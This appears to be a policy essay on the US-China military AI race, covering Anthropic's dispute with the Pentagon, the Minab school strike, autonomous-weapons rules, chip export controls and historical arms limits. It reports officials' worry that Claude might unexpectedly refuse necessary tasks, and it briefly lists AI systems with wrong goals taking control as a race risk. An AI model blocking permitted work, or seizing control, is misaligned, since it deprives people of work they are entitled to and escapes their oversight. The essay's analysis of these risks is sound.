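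A contract shows what a military unit wanted to buy, but not whether the system worked, whether officers trust it, or whether a commander would let it fire without approval. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found that many of the experts worried about poor data, weak networks and unreliable AI, and some thought China was behind.

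US officials describe a greater threat. Michael told the senators that Chinese developers copy American models and remove their safeguards, so people could use the copies to make cyber, biological or chemical weapons. He gave no example of China's armed forces doing so, and he was speaking in support of a very large budget request.

### Does the security dilemma fit?

The interceptor that Michael described is part of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States. Washington sees the shield as a defence, but to Beijing, a shield that works would weaken China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. China would then have a reason to build more missiles, or ones that are harder to stop, which would give Washington a reason to expand the shield.

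Each side also has limited information about the other's plans, and the United States has less. Chinese planners can read Hegseth's memorandum and a $55 billion request months before Congress decides whether to fund it, so even a request that Congress rejects may alarm Beijing. American planners have to guess China's plans from its purchasing notices, and a cautious planner will assume the worst. Better inspection would be of limited help, because a software update can switch the same drone between waiting for human approval and attacking without it.

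The theory fits less well in one respect, because both sides may want more than safety. Hegseth's stated aim is "dominance", and China's leaders may want the ability to take Taiwan. If each side wants an advantage as well as safety, reassurance could slow the race without ending it. We can't tell from the published evidence how much of either programme is a response to the other. Iran, drones in Ukraine and office efficiency would have given the Pentagon reasons to buy AI even if China had no AI.

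### A supplier that refused two uses

In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the military could use its Claude models. It signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, and until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026).

From September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic said in court papers that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions but argued that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

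An unnamed official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that it was unclear what would count as either use, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate case by case or have Claude unexpectedly block a task. That is a serious objection from anyone who has to rely on the software in a war. Michael says the refusal was much broader, and that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His account conflicts with the court papers unless he means the older terms.

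On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. War with Iran began on 28 February, and the military reportedly used Claude in it (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). Within a week, the Pentagon had told its leaders that they could seek exemptions from the phase-out "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" (Reuters, *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout*, 2026).

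Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed:

- **California.** Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the department could choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noted that, days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology.
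- **Washington, D.C.** On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task it considered necessary.

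On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree.

The White House has meanwhile reversed part of the ban by overruling the Pentagon on a contract with the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The Cipher Brief reports that the new contract drops the "any lawful use" wording and restricts the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data. A version of one of the two limits therefore survived at that agency. On 27 October Anthropic announced discounted access for civilian agencies and state governments, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. In November Michael still called the company "definitely" a supply chain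 risk to the Pentagon.

Anthropic's refusal seems to have slowed the military very little. In September Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and had moved Maven months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Google and OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Gan's model predicts roughly this outcome when one company holds back alone. The Pentagon also concluded that it should never again depend on a single model, so the next company that refuses will have less bargaining power.

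### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

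Some of the facts are well established. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. The US target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to the officials, an analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

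Maven's part in the error is disputed. The officials say that staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. They also say some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if Maven worked as designed but staff believed it did more. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

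Maven was running Claude around this time, but there is no public evidence that Claude helped to select the school. Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented the strike. People reviewed and approved the target, so the missiles were not the kind of autonomous weapon that the company refused to support.

The officials blame haste as well as the database error for the attack on the school, though the database had been wrong for years and a slower team using the same entry might have made the same mistake. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 90 seconds, and Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut about 90 percent of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian harm. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, fell from ten people to one.

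If a specialist needs an hour to check each target, ten people working 40 hours a week could check 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one person would need almost six months. AI had removed one bottleneck in the kill chain, but the Pentagon had greatly reduced its capacity for the next step, checking targets. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had left them out of the planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

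A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the finding, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility or released its own report.

The hurry came from a plan to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, not from an AI race with Iran. Minab matters to the race because American commanders gained the advantage of a fast first day, while the harm fell on families in Minab who had no say in how carefully anyone checked the target list.

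### Rules that might slow military AI

**Directive 3000.09**, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some missile defences are exempt.

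The directive is department policy, not a statute, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. Ernst said in May that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Michael answered that it "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries can now do and lessons from Iran. He wants different rules for different levels of risk, which makes sense because a machine that hunts for mines at sea endangers fewer civilians than one that attacks vehicles in a town. A revision could even tighten the rules for the second kind, though nothing in Hegseth's memorandum suggests that it will.

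The two rivals' main point of agreement is a November 2024 statement by President Biden and President Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't define its terms or provide for inspections. It also leaves out AI systems that might warn a president of an attack, though a false warning could mislead a human who is fully in control of the decision. Agreement was easy because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The two governments have no comparable agreement in areas where they see an advantage in being faster, such as drones or missile defence.

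**The UN talks** concern weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. The laws of war already require attackers using such weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. But according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), governments have failed to agree on a dedicated protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines and blinding lasers.

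The convention works by consensus, so a few states can stop the rest. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to block negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). China supported a ban, but only on using autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper, it defined them very narrowly as weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they have started. A drone with an off switch would fall outside that definition, so China could support the ban and still build nearly everything it wanted.

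The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and that the text uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

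The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. It goes further than the 2021 conference did, but no state has to change its weapons during the two years, or necessarily afterwards. In October 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, and they could write a treaty of their own, as other governments did for landmines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make using them less respectable, but it would not bind the states that are racing hardest.

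### Is slow procurement the real brake?

Many people inside the system think the armed forces are held back by how they buy software and train people to use it, and would find the discussion of rules irrelevant. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to an inbox. An analyst quoted by Scientific American said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

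Congress has similar complaints. The Senate Appropriations Committee criticises slow buying of new technology and the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to training. Lawmakers also worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers they gave it, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

A shortage of money can also slow the race. Lackey, whose company sells AI planning software to the military, argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) that the Iran war drained the accounts that pay for such software. The same accounts pay for training, and the US Navy has already cut exercises and flying hours.

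This reply is right for ordinary software. Directive 3000.09 doesn't stop a logistics officer from using an AI agent, so loosening it would not help that officer. The Pentagon can also move fast when its leaders insist, as it did when it replaced the model inside Maven within months.

But "slow procurement" includes both the weeks a form waits for a signature and the weeks spent checking whether a system works, and both are on Hegseth's list of blockers. Getting signatures faster harms nobody, but shortening the checks may put an unreliable system into use. The House's defence policy bill would set up a faster route for approving AI models and a programme to report and investigate AI incidents. Without that programme, Congress would have little way of knowing whether faster approval was causing more mistakes.

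## Chip export controls as a way to slow a rival

Hegseth wants American forces to move faster on AI. The US government also tries to slow China by controlling which AI chips Chinese companies can buy and which chipmaking machines they can use.

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. It also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. That claim covers nearly every advanced AI chip, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

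### Which chips and machines need a licence

BIS gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since November 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Some weaker chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area also need one, because a buyer could otherwise link many of them together.

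If the controls covered only chips, Chinese buyers could turn to Chinese factories. The October 2022 rules therefore also imposed what Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) calls an "effective embargo" on the equipment and know-how for making advanced chips. The United States later negotiated similar limits with Japan and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In December 2024 BIS added to the controls high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

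The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the controls as a way to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance. But in October 2022 officials also said they wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022). That aim is much broader, because the largest possible lead requires slowing China's commercial AI as well. To slow only the military, the US could keep the newest chips from China's army while still letting companies such as Alibaba buy them.

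### From the H800 to the H200

Because the thresholds are published, Nvidia also knows what it may still sell. When BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia made versions for China with slower links between chips, the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS restricted both chips in 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has too little computing power to be good for training large models, but its fast memory makes it good for running finished ones.

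The Trump administration has since changed course several times:

| | US decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 in China | Nvidia plans another modified chip |
| **August 2025** | H20 sales may resume, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government | Beijing raises security concerns about the chip |
| **January 2026** | BIS will consider H200 sales case by case | Washington approves ten Chinese buyers, but they hold back on Beijing's guidance |
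| **November 2026** | Data centres abroad need licensed chips to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Operators already doing so have 90 days to get a licence |

Nvidia's H200 chip is roughly 18 months behind the company's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security will consider licensing chips that score up to 21,000, more than four times the level that triggers the licence requirement. The seller has to show that its exports won't delay American orders and that its shipments of the chip to China are no more than half of those to US customers. A US laboratory also has to test the chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026)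 reports that the US government collects a 25 percent tariff as the chips pass through the country, and that Beijing reportedly worries they could arrive with hidden vulnerabilities.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Chinese government had become at least as serious an obstacle to sales of this chip as the US government.

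Since 2022, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip had been able to rent time on one abroad, for example in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule addresses this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Jane Street's Texas data centre has more than five times as many chips. Linked data centres count as one. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a middleman who trains models for a Chinese customer, but exempts systems that only recommend products or posts. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer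 is American.

Enforcement depends heavily on what a seller knew. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments. The penalty was twice the value of the sales, the most the law allowed, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS has asked for enough money to more than double its enforcement team, and it may need the extra staff. New Matrix, a company that BIS approved to buy H200 chips, has an address in an empty building near Beijing, according to a New York Times investigation described in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026).

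### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI range from almost nothing to about nine months. The main ones come from CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models; the research group Epoch AI; and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports Stanford's headline figure. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested Kimi K3's hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports the most recent scores, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

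| Source and date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025** | Best Chinese and US models on a combined index | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| **Stanford HAI, early 2026** | Scores of the top models | 2.7 percent apart |
| **CAISI, May 2026** | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, on tests in five fields | About 8 months behind |
| **UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026** | Kimi K3 and the best US models in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 steps on average, against 28.5 |
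| **Artificial Analysis, November 2026** | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on a broad index | 47 points, against 65 |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind. CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones, which are harder for a developer to train for. In mathematics and science, DeepSeek's model was only a few points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

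An easy test can hide a gap between models entirely. When Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the US lead, citing a test of web-page coding. Bloomberg Businessweek then asked seven models to build a coffee shop's website. Most of the sites worked perfectly, but Kimi's cost $11.91 and Anthropic's $48.99, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). China has caught up at building business websites, but as of July it had not caught up at breaking into well-defended networks.

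Even a gap in months depends on how it is measured. Suppose US models score 100 in January and 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is three months behind when compared with the June model, but eight months behind when compared with the January one. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit trend lines to both countries' models and compare those, which is roughly what CAISI does. People also confuse the Chinese gap with the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Epoch AI (2026) puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four months since January.

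The gap seems to have grown this autumn. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months. However, Artificial Analysis changed its methods around the same time, so part of the change in scores may come from the new tests. All these figures leave out unreleased models.

### Did the controls slow China?

We can't tell whether the controls worked from the size of the gap between American and Chinese companies. Suppose Chinese companies would have been three months behind without the controls and are eight months behind with them. The controls would then have set them back five months, but observers would see only the eight-month gap, and a critic could cite how narrow it is as proof that the controls had failed. It is just as easy to wrongly credit the controls for the American lead. US private investment in AI was 23 times China's in the Stanford figures, so American companies might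 well have led without any controls.

What we can do is look at how Chinese companies got their computing, and how they managed with less of it.

Stockpiles delayed the effect of the controls. A chip bought in 2023 can train models for years, and warnings of a new rule give companies time to stock up. The Congressional Research Service reports that a 2020 antitrust decision also requires Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of chips in advance.

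Smuggling is much harder to measure. US suspicion has centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies diverting any to China and that Washington has hidden trackers in some shipments. The chips may have stayed in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and still served Chinese customers, since renting them out was largely legal until November.

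Rented computing may matter more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that rented computing could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. If he is right, the strong Chinese models of 2026 provide little evidence of what China could do without American chips.

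Chinese chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, but those chips need high-bandwidth memory, which some experts consider China's main bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some US officials came to believe a complete ban was speeding up Huawei's progress, and that this was part of the case for selling the H200. The argument has some force, because a ban hands Huawei customers who would otherwise prefer Nvidia. But China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the ban.

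**Efficient training** lets a company do more with the chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about a fifth as much computing to train as OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, yet it scored far higher on the same index. GPT-5 took perhaps 16 times as much computing as Kimi, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative, and scored only modestly higher than Kimi. Efficient methods can therefore make up for a large shortage of chips, but they don't remove the disadvantage, because American companies can use the same methods on more chips.

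**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to respond similarly. No chip crosses a border, so chip controls can't prevent it. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. If the gap keeps growing, it will be hard to separate the effect of these defences from that of the chip rules.

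The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from the companies they restrict. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but this was awkward for a founder to admit. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, while Bloomberg found spare capacity in Asian data centres. Both are what one would expect if Chinese companies wanted to rent chips and no longer could.

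The controls have probably delayed China's most advanced models by months rather than years, though nobody has shown how many months. The limits on renting chips may matter more than several of the earlier rules. There is much less reason to think that the controls have slowed the use of AI in China, since a company can do most ordinary work with a model that is six months old.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

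Amodei argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

Suppose American companies lead China by eight months. If they stopped and China continued at full speed, China would catch up in eight months. If the American companies slowed to half speed instead, China would need 16 months, during which American models would make eight months' worth of progress. Either way, safety researchers would gain eight months. Chip controls could add to this by slowing China as well. If China advanced at 80 percent of full speed and American companies at half speed, China would take almost 27 months to catch up.

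Amodei's argument assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies learn a good deal by distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States would give up less by holding back than his argument suggests. Better defences against distillation would widen the American lead, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow Chinese companies.

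A lead also does nothing for safety unless the leader uses it to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. The policies she examined implied that a larger lead was always better. If that is the view, no lead will ever seem large enough to slow down. Export controls may even speed up the leader. Because chips are scarce, those that Nvidia can't sell in China go to other buyers, often American cloud companies, and the January 2026 rule explicitly protects American orders.

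The main objection is that controls push China to race harder and make it distrust any offer to slow down. China's official texts support this objection to some extent. On 18 October 2023, the day after BIS announced its tighter rules, Xi Jinping launched the *Global AI Governance Initiative*. It calls for AI to remain under human control, but also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In April 2025, Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China had to master advanced chips and basic software for itself. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening US-China relations were damaging cooperation on AI risks.

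Beijing would oppose controls on Chinese companies whatever their effect on safety, and its drive for self-sufficiency began long before the controls. The controls have not ruled out every agreement. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons two years after the controls began. Controls can evidently also lead China to negotiate. In July 2025 Washington dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets.

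Washington has used chip export controls to get magnets, a trade truce and a share of Nvidia's sales. Each deal makes it harder to convince Beijing that the controls exist for security, and leaves Washington less to offer if the two governments ever negotiate over how fast to develop AI.

### The case for racing and its critics

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, it matters greatly which state controls it, and some rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing add that AGI would bring large benefits, so sooner is better, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study. They also expect recursive self-improvement, which could make a small lead decisive.

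Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one that refuses to slow itself down and also tries to slow its competitors. Export controls are an example of the second policy, which Amodei accepts even though he rejects the first. An argument against racing is therefore not automatically an argument against export controls.

Their own objection begins with the number of ways in which a race could end in catastrophe:

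- AI systems with the wrong goals could take control.
- The winner could use obedient systems to dominate everyone else.
- A state that expected to lose could start a war first.
- A series of rapid disruptions could wear down institutions until they collapsed.
- People could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lost control without any single failure.

These five dangers rest on different assumptions, so an argument against one does not rule out the others. If each independently had a 3 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14 percent.

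This is a strong reply to anyone who counts only the benefits of winning. It is weaker against someone who is certain that China will race anyway, because most of these dangers would then remain even if the United States held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its opponent through deterrence and offers of cooperation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what China is trying to do.

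### Is talk of a race exaggerated?

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even before there is one. It can encourage developers to cut corners on safety, raise the risk of conflict and crowd out cooperation. It can also start the race it describes, because each side takes the other's talk as a statement of intent.

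The exaggeration has a precedent. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but its missile build-up continued.

Qian thinks something similar is happening with AI. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet Americans keep hearing that China is about to win. She argues that they mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and a few striking examples for the whole picture. American companies have a reason to encourage this impression. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has argued that restrictions on its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China.

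The evidence on China's goals is mixed. The government's plans emphasise putting AI to use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and sets no comparable target for building AGI. Some Chinese companies have stated goals much closer to those of their American rivals. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's destination, and Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence. So the claim that only Washington promotes a race to superintelligence may be roughly right about governments, but it is wrong about companies.

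China's 2017 plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 came well before the US restricted its access to chips, so American talk of a race can't have created that ambition. That talk may still affect what China does next. If Xi concludes that the US is trying to build a decisive weapon, he has a reason to fund one too. Neither government now seems ready to slow down.

The export controls make China's intentions harder to judge. Chinese companies may train smaller models because their government cares more about useful products than about superintelligence, or because they can't get enough chips. While the controls are in place, American officials can't tell much from the models about which explanation is right.

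## The 1922 battleship treaty and the 1974 gene-splicing pause

Export controls slow a rival against its will, but in two earlier contests the competitors slowed themselves. The main naval powers stopped building battleships in 1922, and molecular biologists put off certain experiments in 1974. Vinge argued that forbidding an advance only hands it to someone else. One clear exception is enough to refute that as a universal rule, but two famous cases can't show how often restraint works, and some well-known attempts have failed. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recounts that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history.

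### Why three navies were ready to stop

Capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, were the most powerful warships of the time. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and in 1919 he proposed adding more than 50 first-line ships, according to the U.S. Navy. Japan's navy wanted eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers to deter the Americans. Britain still had the strongest fleet and planned new ships to keep its lead.

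Japan's naval budget rose from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, the historian John Maurer writes in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. He adds that in 1921 the Japanese economy shrank by more than 8 percent and the British economy by 9.7 percent. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for Japan's naval programme, said he was at his "wit's end" over how to pay for it.

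David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, hated the idea of American naval supremacy, but his government concluded that Britain could keep up only through "overwhelming expenditure". Britain also owed the United States large war debts. The Americans could best afford a race, but many voters didn't want one. Congress voted by a large majority for talks on naval cuts, which forced the new president, Warren Harding, to pursue them, although he had wanted to finish Wilson's ships.

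Harding privately told a journalist what would happen if the others refused to stop: "If it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it." Britain and Japan had good reason to take that seriously, since they expected to lose. All three governments preferred a joint stop to a race, but none wanted to stop alone, which makes this close to a trust dilemma. They favoured restraint mainly because each would have to bear its own costs in a race.

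### What the treaty limited

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each navy to give up. Five powers signed a treaty the following February. The limits and ship numbers in the table below come from the treaty's text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The last column, which covers only the three main rivals and includes unfinished ships, comes from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

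| | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Aircraft-carrier limit (tons) | Capital ships kept at first | Capital-ship tonnage given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 | 771,000 |
| **British Empire** | 525,000 | 135,000 | 22 | 591,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 | 415,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 | – |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 | – |

The powers agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, although Britain could build two and France and Italy could begin replacements from 1927. No new capital ship could weigh more than 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Within six months, a navy had to strip the guns, ammunition and aiming equipment from the ships it had promised to scrap. Within 18 months, it had to sink them, break them up or, in a few cases, convert them for target practice.

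Japan's admirals had demanded 70 percent of American tonnage. Katō accepted 60 percent in return for a British and American promise not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which gave Japan a stronger position near home.

The limits were practical because battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide", as 19FortyFive puts it. A battleship takes years to build, and only a few very large shipyards can build one. The treaty defined a capital ship as any new warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that was above 10,000 tons or had guns wider than 8 inches. Each power had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement, when it laid the keel, and how large the ship would be.

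The 1922 treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them for counting ships. Inspections usually risk revealing a weapon's weak points, a drawback that *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also describes, but a foreign observer could count battleships without learning much about theirs.

Weight was harder to check, because the thickness of a ship's armour isn't visible from outside. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of earlier treaties as possible models, notes that signatories violated the naval limits. Italy, for example, built cruisers well above the 10,000 tons allowed, which the British confirmed in 1936 when the *Gorizia* was in dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs. Still, a cruiser 15 percent over the limit upsets the naval balance much less than a secret battleship would.

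### Where the competition went

The three main rivals laid down no capital ships until 1937, apart from the two Britain was allowed. But the treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, and navies soon built cruisers as large as the 10,000-ton ceiling allowed. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) cites the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan led the world in heavy cruisers and meant them as "substitutes" for battleships. Competition also grew in destroyers and submarines.

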